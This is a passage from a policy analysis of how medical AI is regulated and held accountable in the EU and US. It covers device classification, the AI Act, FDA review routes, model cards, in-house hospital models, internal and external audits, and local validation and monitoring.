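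EDRi objects that AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also argues that regulators will struggle to spot misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, which are exempt from most of the Act's requirements. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement, but according to a summary on Mondaq, the wider use of sensitive data was one of their main concerns. The worry about oversight is serious, because documented safeguards do little if no regulator reads the documents, but without ethnicity data the Optum bias might have gone unnoticed.

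Because of the ban on sharing, a hospital that knows its patients' ethnicity apparently cannot use Article 4a to pass those records to a developer that lacks them. The hospital would have to run the test itself and report only the results for each group.

### What the hospital needs to tell the developer

Alderman and colleagues point out that only the people who created a dataset can know some of its limitations. Suppose the X-ray archive labels an image "clear" whenever the original radiologist reported no nodule, but the developer assumes that later scans confirmed this. Some of the "clear" images will show tumours that the radiologist missed, and the software will learn to treat them as healthy. Its test results may still look good if the test images have the same faulty labels.

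To prevent this, the hospital needs to say who labelled the images and what evidence they used. It should describe the patients and scanners, state which patients are missing, give the dates when equipment or practice changed, and report what it told patients about the use of their data. Article 10 makes the developer responsible for examining much of this, but gives the hospital no duty to supply it. Article 25 requires written agreements between developers and their suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but does not mention datasets. Until the Health Data Space rules apply, the developer mostly has to get this information by contract.

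If it does not, an inquiry into the missed tumour could find that the hospital shared the archive lawfully and that the developer described the data honestly, as far as it understood them, without requiring either to explain what "clear" meant.

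## Who answers for the model?

The developer of the X-ray software trains a model on the hospital's archive. In both the European Union and the United States, the developer must justify that model to an outside body before selling it. In the EU, this body is usually a private organisation that the developer chooses and pays. In the US, it is a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both judge the model against the developer's declared purpose for it, so they ask different questions about software meant to help a radiologist find nodules than about software meant to rule out cancer without a radiologist.

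### Device classes and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. A sister regulation, the IVDR, has covered tests on blood, tissue and other samples since May 2022. Software falls under these laws if its developer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise both laws, lists the MDR's four risk classes: class I (low), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). The IVDR has its own four classes, which also account for risk to public health.

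Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most radiology software is in class IIa or IIb, partly because a radiologist also looks at the image, though a strict reader might put the X-ray software in class III because a missed tumour can kill.

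Developers certify most class I products themselves. A notified body must examine products in the higher classes before developers can attach the CE marking and sell them. By December 2025, national authorities had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR.

The notified body reads the developer's technical documentation and clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device does what the developer intends. For the X-ray software, an assessor might ask how many nodules the software found in the test images, who decided which images contained one, and whether the patients resembled those in ordinary hospitals. The notified body also audits the developer's quality management, and it can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. Once the product is on sale, the developer must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, and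 the authority can order the product off the market.

However, a notified body is a forum paid by the companies it judges. The European Commission's evaluation of the two regulations found that they had made devices safer and oversight of notified bodies stricter, but that compliance costs were often disproportionate and notified bodies' practices still varied across the EU. Two developers with similar evidence may therefore get different decisions.

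### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to devices from 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical AI is high-risk if it is both a device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to check that device. Imaging and decision-support software nearly always needs a notified body, so nearly all of it is high-risk. If the EU moved such software into class I, it would lose both the high-risk status and the independent check.

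The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people's health. A feature that arranges a scanner's menus could therefore avoid the high-risk duties, but the X-ray software could not, because it is itself the device.

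Emergency triage software has an earlier deadline, 2 December 2027, because the AI Act lists it separately as high-risk, along with uses outside medicine such as recruitment. Orrick notes that listed systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, except that those public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case. A public hospital could therefore keep using an old, unmodified triage tool until August 2030 before the duties applied to it.

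Three of the Act's articles apply most directly to the model as a product. Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the main design choices, the data, the testing methods and the results. The developer can include this in the file it already prepares under device law.

Article 13 covers the instructions the hospital receives. They must state the software's purpose, its accuracy, when it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of patients. If tests had shown that the X-ray software often misses nodules behind the heart, the developer would have to say so there. This would fix the failed handover, which is hard to place at any of the three levels, if the hospital passes the instructions on and the radiologist reads them.

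Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum. A notified body must decide whether finding 95 of every 100 nodules is enough, and most of the harmonised standards that should help it decide are still missing.

### One law or two

Manufacturers have long complained that this arrangement regulates them twice. The dispute concerns Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to the products they cover. Hardly any of those duties apply directly to products under Section B laws, and the Commission instead writes AI requirements into the product laws themselves.

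In March 2026, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both regimes. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed. Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final text moved machinery to Section B, but not medical devices.

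The Commission can remove individual AI Act duties for medical device manufacturers where device law already contains equivalent ones. It must also ask the standards bodies for unified standards that cover both laws. But Orrick reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the act clarifying how the two sets of rules fit together. The duties begin the same day, so a developer may have to prepare for requirements that the Commission then removes.

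In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and IVDR to make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Only a limited part of the AI Act would still apply.

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026), a director at MedTech Europe, makes the industry's case against assessing medical AI twice. The developer of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, for example, must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts argues that a second assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients, and could treat the AI's risks separately from the clinical setting in which they arise. Olbrechts wants to keep the requirements on data, transparency and human oversight, but have notified bodies assess them under device law.

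Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by three academic lawyers, answers that the AI Act already lets developers combine the two assessments. This is a good reply to the claim about a second assessment, since the same notified body can check both sets of requirements, but developers still have to work out where two laws that use different terms require the same evidence.

The lawyers also argue that device law focuses on safety and performance, and does not fully deal with biased training data, opaque models or unequal results between groups of patients. Moving to Section B would leave protection against these problems to future legislation, with no guaranteed date or content. Olbrechts concedes that the transition risk is real and that not every notified body has the expertise to assess AI. He urges the Commission to write specific AI requirements with clear dates into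 device law.

The argument about delay has lost some force since March, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties to 2028, but a fixed date is still better for patients than none. The lawyers' argument about hospitals is stronger. The AI Act places duties on deployers as well as developers, whereas device law is aimed mainly at manufacturers. Parliament could copy every requirement for the model into the MDR and still leave hospitals with no comparable duty to train staff or monitor the software. That would weaken accountability at the process level even though the product-level requirements were preserved.

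The member states appear to have changed position. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, a month after the Council had secured the opposite in the AI Act negotiations. Some wanted changes to the Commission's proposed powers to write the AI requirements. Governments also questioned several other powers it had requested over definitions and annexes.

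Health ministers agreed on a compromise from the Irish presidency on 8 December 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform in *Medizinprodukte* but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave gaps. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, some of which are notified bodies and earn money from these checks. Its alternative partly takes this interest into account, because manufacturers with a proven record of quality would face less testing and lower costs, while the general requirements would stay in place.

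Parliament's public health committee has approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a common text. Developers will have to comply with both regimes from August 2028 unless the new law takes effect before then.

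### Three routes through the FDA

American law also sorts devices by risk, and the FDA reviews them itself. Nearly all AI devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and no technical difference may raise new kinds of safety questions. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low to moderate, the developer can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category that later developers can cite. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must supply direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

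Because equivalence is a relative standard, the FDA can clear the X-ray software for performing about as well as an earlier nodule finder, without deciding whether either product improves patients' health. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced cleared AI devices back through the earlier devices they were compared with, and found that more than a third descended from a first-generation device that contained no AI. After a series of such comparisons, a product can be very different from the device that the original evidence supported.

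Models also change after sale. A developer may want to retrain its X-ray software on images from a new brand of scanner, and a significant change normally needs another FDA review. Since December 2022, Congress has let developers agree on changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the developer will make and test each one, and it assesses the benefits and risks. For the new scanner, it might specify a set of test images and a minimum share of nodules that the retrained model must find. If the model passes, the developer can release it without returning to the FDA. The developer cannot use the plan to release a model that fails or to add a use that the plan does not cover.

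The AI Act has a similar provision. Changes that the developer set out in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment. Under both systems, the developer justifies a method for changing the model as well as the model itself. This makes the plan partly a process-level mechanism, and its value depends on someone later checking that the developer followed it.

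### Software that the FDA does not review

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
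3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The X-ray software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. Software that compares a patient's records with a published guideline and lists suitable antibiotics can meet all four. In the EU, the same software would generally need assessment by a notified body, because Rule 11 covers software that informs treatment decisions even when the clinician can check its reasoning.

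Whether software qualifies depends largely on how the FDA interprets the criteria. In guidance from September 2022, it interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software could qualify if it offered a list of options, but not if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. The FDA cited automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which it expected to be stronger when a clinician sees a single answer or has little time.

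The FDA relaxed this position in new guidance on 6 January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA also gives less weight to automation bias. Urgency still matters, mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician who must act within minutes has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for an immediate, life-threatening condition therefore remains a device that needs review.

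Under the change, a program that proposes a diagnosis for a radiologist's report can be sold without review if it uses her written findings, but not if it analyzes the X-ray itself.

The new policy has a sensible rationale, because when a guideline recommends exactly one drug, requiring software to list inferior alternatives would not help the clinician. But for unreviewed software, the developer decides when only one option is appropriate. The FDA has chosen not to enforce device law against these products, rather than declaring them outside it, and could reverse that choice without Congress.

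When a product escapes review, no forum questions its developer before sale. To exempt software, the fourth criterion requires that the clinician be able to check its recommendations, which in effect replaces the FDA's judgment with hers. She can check whether a recommendation matches a guideline, but she is much less able to discover that the software fails for one group of patients, because she sees only her own cases. Regulators and researchers can find such patterns by examining thousands of cases, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the Optum algorithm.

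### Generative AI

Premarket review works best when a product has a narrow purpose and a limited range of outputs. The X-ray software marks a spot or leaves it unmarked, so a tester can count its errors. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, produces free text in response to almost any question. It may give different answers to the same question, and a developer cannot test every conversation in advance. If the product runs on another company's model, that company may update the model after the tests.

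In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper ranks risk by how independently the device acts and how serious an error would be. A tool that drafts a routine letter for a doctor to correct would rank low on both, while one that adjusts a patient's insulin without anyone's approval would rank high.

The axes distinguish cases that existing categories do not clearly separate. For example, a program that suggests cancer treatments to a specialist acts with little independence, but a mistake could be fatal. A program that answers patients' questions about minor skin complaints may act alone, though most of its errors would do little harm. Independence is hard to measure because a doctor who must approve every draft has formal control but may add very little when approving two hundred in an afternoon. A product's independence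 therefore depends partly on the hospital's staffing, which the developer does not control and the FDA does not regulate.

A discussion paper creates no duties, so until the FDA or Congress goes further, developers of generative devices have to use the same three routes as other device developers.

### How well does review work?

By the summer of 2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Researchers who examined the FDA's published summaries of these devices found that many contain little evidence about patients.

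*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 FDA-approved AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Of the 505 studies, only 12 were randomised, fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter gave them by age group. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

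These studies measure only what is public. The FDA receives much more than it publishes, so a summary that omits ethnicity does not prove that nobody asked about it. A developer may have given the FDA a full account while telling hospitals very little. The missing information still matters to a hospital deciding whether the X-ray software suits its patients, because it has only the public summary and whatever the developer chooses to share.

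Not every device needs a randomised trial. Stored X-rays with known outcomes can show how many nodules the software finds. But finding out whether radiologists detect more cancers with the software, or search less carefully when it marks nothing, requires a study of radiologists using it. The tumour may have been missed because of how the radiologist used the software.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement. More testing before sale might have caught the faults that emerged so early.

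The other 94% may still have faults, since a recall requires someone to notice a fault and report it. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when software misses a nodule, the radiologist sees an unmarked image that looks the same as a correct result. The error may surface a year later or never. Many recalls also lead only to a software update, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

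Europe publishes less because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, which leaves out most radiology software. Researchers have had to search for published studies instead. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 products with a CE marking. A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues (2025) covered 173 products and found such evidence for 66%, up from 36%, but about a third still had none.

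### Model cards

A model card documents a model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card states who built the model, what it is for and which uses to avoid. It describes the training and test data, reports performance separately for relevant groups, and lists known limitations. The breakdown by group is the most useful part for a hospital, because a good average can hide poor results for some patients. A card might show that the X-ray software finds 95% of nodules overall but only 80% in patients with scarred lungs.

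The FDA included a sample card in draft guidance for AI devices in January 2025, but developers don't have to use it. By contrast, the disclosure rule for predictive tools in certified health-record software has, since January 2025, required 31 items of information about each tool, including how the developer tested it for fairness and how often it is updated. The rule matters most for tools that the FDA does not review, because for many of them it is the only federal requirement to disclose such details.

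HHS proposed cutting back this rule, citing a lack of evidence that the cards are clinically useful. That reason has some merit at the bedside, since few busy doctors would consult a card before acting on an alert. But a hospital's purchasing committee could use the same card to reject a tool, and an investigator could use it to find out what the hospital should have known. The lack of evidence for bedside use does not settle whether cards help with purchasing or investigations.

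A card's usefulness also depends on how candid the developer is. The federal rule requires certain entries but no minimum performance, and a hospital that finds an entry vague can complain or buy from another developer. Article 13 of the AI Act will require much of the same information in a device's instructions, but a notified body can question what the developer has written and refuse a certificate.

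### Models that hospitals build themselves

All of these controls depend on one organisation selling a model to another. But many large hospitals have their own data scientists, who train models on the hospital's records and install them without a sale. The hospital is then the data supplier, developer and deployer.

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make a device for its own use without a notified body if it has suitable quality management, does not pass the device to another legal entity, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must also publish a declaration and give the national authority information on request. Because no notified body assesses the device, a model made this way apparently also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices. A model for emergency triage could still be high-risk because the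 Act lists that use separately. But a hospital could train its own model to find nodules on the same archive as a commercial developer and face far less regulatory scrutiny.

US hospitals have generally used their own models without submitting them to the FDA, which concentrates on products that companies market. The disclosure rule for health record software does not cover these models, because it requires the software company to describe the tools it supplies, not those its customers build.

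Lighter rules have a reasonable justification. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids a common cause of failure, a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those in the clinic. Its engineers can talk to the radiologists who use the software and fix it within days. A full conformity assessment might cost more than the model, and the hospital would then abandon the model or buy a product that suits its patients less well.

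But the exemption removes the outside forum from the product level in the case where one organisation has the most control over the result. If an in-house nodule finder missed the tumour, the hospital would be investigating its own data, model and installation. An inspectorate could ask questions afterwards, but only the hospital's own staff would be entitled to refuse the model before it was used on the first patient.

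## How are development and deployment checked?

A hospital that builds its own nodule finder has to check its own work, and a hospital that buys one has to do similar checks. A notified body or the FDA has examined the developer's evidence for the purchased software, but neither checks whether it suits the hospital's scanners and patients.

A hospital can install a good product badly. Suppose the developer tested the X-ray software on people standing in front of a fixed machine, and the hospital also connects it to the portable machines that staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to stand. The software passed review, but it could make far more errors on those images. Even good software misses some nodules when a hospital uses it carefully. An inspectorate that looked only at outcomes would question that hospital over a missed tumour and overlook one that skipped every check but was lucky.

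Under English administrative law, courts reviewing a public body's decision generally examine how it was made rather than whether it was right, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) explain in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Judges check whether the body considered all the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant and avoided even the appearance of bias. They can mostly apply these tests to an automated decision without understanding the model's inner workings, by looking at who chose the training data, what went into the system and how people used the output. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach for both companies and public bodies, but not the legal standards themselves.

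### Records that let an outsider reconstruct events

For the process level, Bagave and colleagues rely on traceability and reviewability, two ideas about record-keeping. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) writes that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link them to the people responsible. For the missed tumour, an investigator would need to know which version of the software was running that day, which images the developer had trained it on, and whether the hospital had changed any settings.

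Reviewability, the term that Cobbe and colleagues use, covers more of the organisation's conduct. They divide the work into four stages:

- **Commissioning:** defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system.
- **Model building:** collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model.
- **Decision-making:** installing the system, using it and dealing with the consequences.
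- **Investigation:** auditing the system and disclosing information about it.

Earlier accounts of machine learning mostly began with the data and ended when the system went live, so they left out the reasons for wanting a system. But if the hospital's board bought the X-ray software to clear a backlog, and so expected radiologists to read faster, the board's minutes may explain more about the missed tumour than the model does.

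Organisations often fail to keep such records because it doesn't occur to anyone that they will matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Recording everything is also a problem, because an investigator who receives 40,000 pages may never find the important one. Some organisations bury information this way on purpose. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the forum that will ask for them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a hospital must guess years ahead which forum will ask, and a professional board would want quite different records from a data protection authority.

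Even good records don't settle whether anyone acted well. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, points out that organisations approximate traceability with ticket and build numbers, and that the resulting record doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad. A log might show that an engineer raised the threshold for flagging nodules in March and that a manager approved the change the same afternoon. Someone with the standing to judge still has to decide whether fewer false alarms were worth more missed tumours.

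### What developers and hospitals must keep, monitor and report

The AI Act makes some of these records compulsory, although for medical devices the duties begin only in August 2028.

Under Article 9, the developer must manage risk throughout the product's life. It must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revisit this analysis as information comes in from hospitals. Article 17 requires a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

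Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Developers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The patient with the missed tumour found out after a year. If the hospital had kept its logs for only six months, it could lawfully have deleted the relevant one by then, unless other law, such as the rules on medical records, required it to keep the log longer. A developer of cancer software should therefore find it hard to argue that six months suits the system's purpose.

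Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how its product performs after sale, following a written plan. Much of that data has to come from hospitals, which Article 26 requires to monitor the system. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the authorities. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which could cover the portable X-rays. But Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

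Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of harm to health. A developer would therefore report a single missed tumour under device law. If the software regularly missed tumours in one ethnic group, the developer might have to report under both laws.

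Three international standards set out routine procedures for meeting duties like these. ISO 13485 covers quality management for medical devices, including how a company controls its designs and suppliers and handles complaints. The FDA incorporated it into its manufacturing rules from February 2026, so a developer can now use largely the same system in the US and Europe. ISO 14971 covers risk management. The developer lists hazards, estimates how likely and severe each is, reduces them, judges the risk that remains and keeps collecting information after sale.

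ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a hospital could also seek certification. A certifier checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance, but does not test whether a particular model finds tumours. Certification does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act, because only the EU's harmonised standards can do that.

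### An internal audit, step by step

Outsiders carried out most of the well-known audits of AI systems, testing products after they had affected people. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google at the time, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. They drew on practices from aerospace, finance and medical devices, and admitted that the audit process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

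Their audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, with little direct examination of the system. During mapping, they find out who built each part and interview those people, because decisions that made sense for individual parts can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method in which a team lists how each step could fail, the consequences, and how likely and serious each failure would be.

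The auditors then collect the documents that the developers should already have produced, such as datasheets and model cards. They record any missing documents as a finding and can require the team to write them. In the testing stage, they try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on fixes with the engineers, but managers decide whether to launch.

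Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients, one that wants photo booths to take a picture when people smile and one that wants to screen families for child abuse. The photo booth company could go ahead after retraining its model on more varied faces, but the child abuse project might have to stop. The examples show how the audit would run, but not whether a real company would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice.

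*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts these stages to healthcare. It splits the tasks between the developer, who can change the model, and the user, who can change only how the hospital uses it.

| Stage | Documents from the general internal audit | Documents from the medical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment | Statements of intended use and intended impact |
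| Mapping | List of the people involved; interview transcripts; first version of the FMEA | Map of the AI system and of the patient's path through care; ranked list of risks |
| Artifact collection | Checklist; datasheets; model cards | Checklist; datasheets, including one for the hospital's own data; diagram of how data reach the model; earlier evaluations |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of ethical risks | Analysis of errors; results for subgroups; results of attempts to make the system fail |
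| Reflection | Plan for repairs; full history of the design; summary report | Plan for reducing risk; summary report; plan for the next audit |

The medical version is more useful to a hospital because it includes documents on the patient's path through care. For X-ray software, these documents would show what happens to an image before the software receives it and what happens to the patient after a wrong answer, including whether anyone would notice it.

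Liu and colleagues draw on an audit of software that detects hip fractures. The auditors decided what to examine first by scoring each risk from one to four for severity and again for frequency. They considered a third score for how easily staff would detect a failure, but dropped it because the existing workflow would have caught hardly any failures.

The software was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. When the auditors reviewed each error, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Nobody had labelled these patients as a group, so the auditors went back and labelled every such case, and found that the software was wrong in half of them.

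A standard breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity would probably have missed this. Software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had a similar weakness. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the software had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it worked less well for the patients who most needed it.

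After an audit, the developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. The hospital can add a human check, exclude some patients or withdraw the software. Excluding patients with abnormal hips may be the safest choice, but Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions could create a two-tier service. They also recommend "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If the software falls below one, the hospital stops using it immediately. This part of the method best fits Bovens's definition because it sets a consequence before anyone knows what the audit will find.

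The hip-fracture audit shows that this approach can find a dangerous fault, but not how often audits do so or whether patients fare better in hospitals that carry them out.

### Who sees an audit and who can act on it

For accountability, who receives an audit's findings and what they can do about them matter more than how close the auditor is to the organisation it examines, which is how researchers often classify audits.

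| Auditor | Who sees the findings | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's or hospital's own audit team | Managers | Managers, by delaying or stopping the system |
| A consultant whom the organisation hires | The client, which may keep them private | The client |
| A notified body or accreditor whom the organisation pays | The auditor and the client; others may see only the certificate | The auditor, by refusing or withdrawing the certificate |
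| An independent researcher or journalist | Everyone, if the findings are published | Nobody directly, though regulators, courts and customers may react |
| A regulator's inspector | The regulator and the organisation, and sometimes the public | The regulator |

Outside auditors are more independent than internal ones but usually have less access. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors can often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect their training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but they share an interest with their employer, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can turn into reputation management. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because internal audit documents can supply evidence for external audits.

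Limited access hinders audits of healthcare AI less than one might expect. According to Liu and colleagues, auditors rarely need the training data, since a model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly elsewhere. Auditors get most of the benefit from a datasheet and a way to run new cases through the model. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed bias in Optum's algorithm using only its scores and a hospital's records, although New York's regulators were the ones who then put pressure on the company.

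A consultant's private report is the weakest form in the table, because the client can withhold it if it is critical and advertise it if it is favourable. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the auditing business and concluded that, without common standards, claims that an AI system has been audited are difficult to verify and could make bias and harm worse. A hospital that hears such a claim from a salesperson should at least ask who paid for the audit, what criteria the auditor used and whether the hospital may read the report.

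### Testing and monitoring in the hospital

In local validation, a hospital tests whether a product works on its own patients. The hospital can run the X-ray software on past images with known outcomes, or on new ones without showing radiologists the results. American hospitals had good reason to do this after a widely used sepsis alert performed much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported.

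Small hospitals may have too few cases to check a developer's accuracy claims. Suppose a hospital collects 50 old X-rays with confirmed tumours and the software finds 45 of them, or 90%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The hospital therefore can't tell whether the software matches the developer's claim of 95% or misses one tumour in five. If one X-ray in 200 shows a tumour, even this inconclusive test requires about 10,000 images, with follow-up to establish which patients had cancer. Breaking the results down by ethnicity or type of scanner requires many more images.

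A model needs repeated testing because its performance can drift when the patients change, the hospital buys a new scanner, or the developer updates the software. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) sets out a simple monitoring routine. Every day or week, a program compares the model's recent accuracy and incoming data with a baseline. If a measure moves beyond a set limit, the program opens an incident and alerts the data scientists, the product team and a named clinician. If safety is at stake, the hospital goes back to an earlier version or lets the new one run without showing clinicians its results.

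The routine works well when outcomes are known quickly, as they are for a model that predicts how long patients will stay. Missed tumours may take a year to come to light, so a hospital has to watch for indirect signs. If the software usually marks 8% of X-rays and this falls to 5% in the week after a new scanner arrives, someone should investigate, though the patients that week may have been healthier. Liu and colleagues add that hospitals seldom measure how accurate their clinicians are at specific tasks. British screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease are exceptions. Elsewhere, a committee may learn that its software misses 7% of nodules but not know whether its radiologists miss more.

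Incident reports can catch problems that routine monitoring misses. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions that involve no such harm. These rules don't cover software that the FDA does not treat as a device. In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, described the aim as filling a gap in clinical data. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported that healthcare providers can submit risks as well as errors. ECRI can investigate and warn other hospitals, but it cannot order a developer to fix anything. Its scheme serves learning more than accountability, which may make people more willing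 to report.

### Committees, guidance and certificates

In many hospitals, a governance committee decides which AI systems to buy, who tests them and when to switch them off. The main American guidance comes from two private bodies: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. When the two announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said they aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations.

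The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published their guidance on 17 September 2025. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) lists seven elements of responsible use: policies and governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality checks, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* notes that the recommendations include local validation, which Article 26 of the AI Act leaves out. However, the guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

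In 2026, CHAI published more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission began to offer a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification's standards cover governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The certification does not cover individual AI products, so it is evidence that a hospital has a system for checking its software, but not direct evidence about any particular product, such as the software that reads patients' X-rays.

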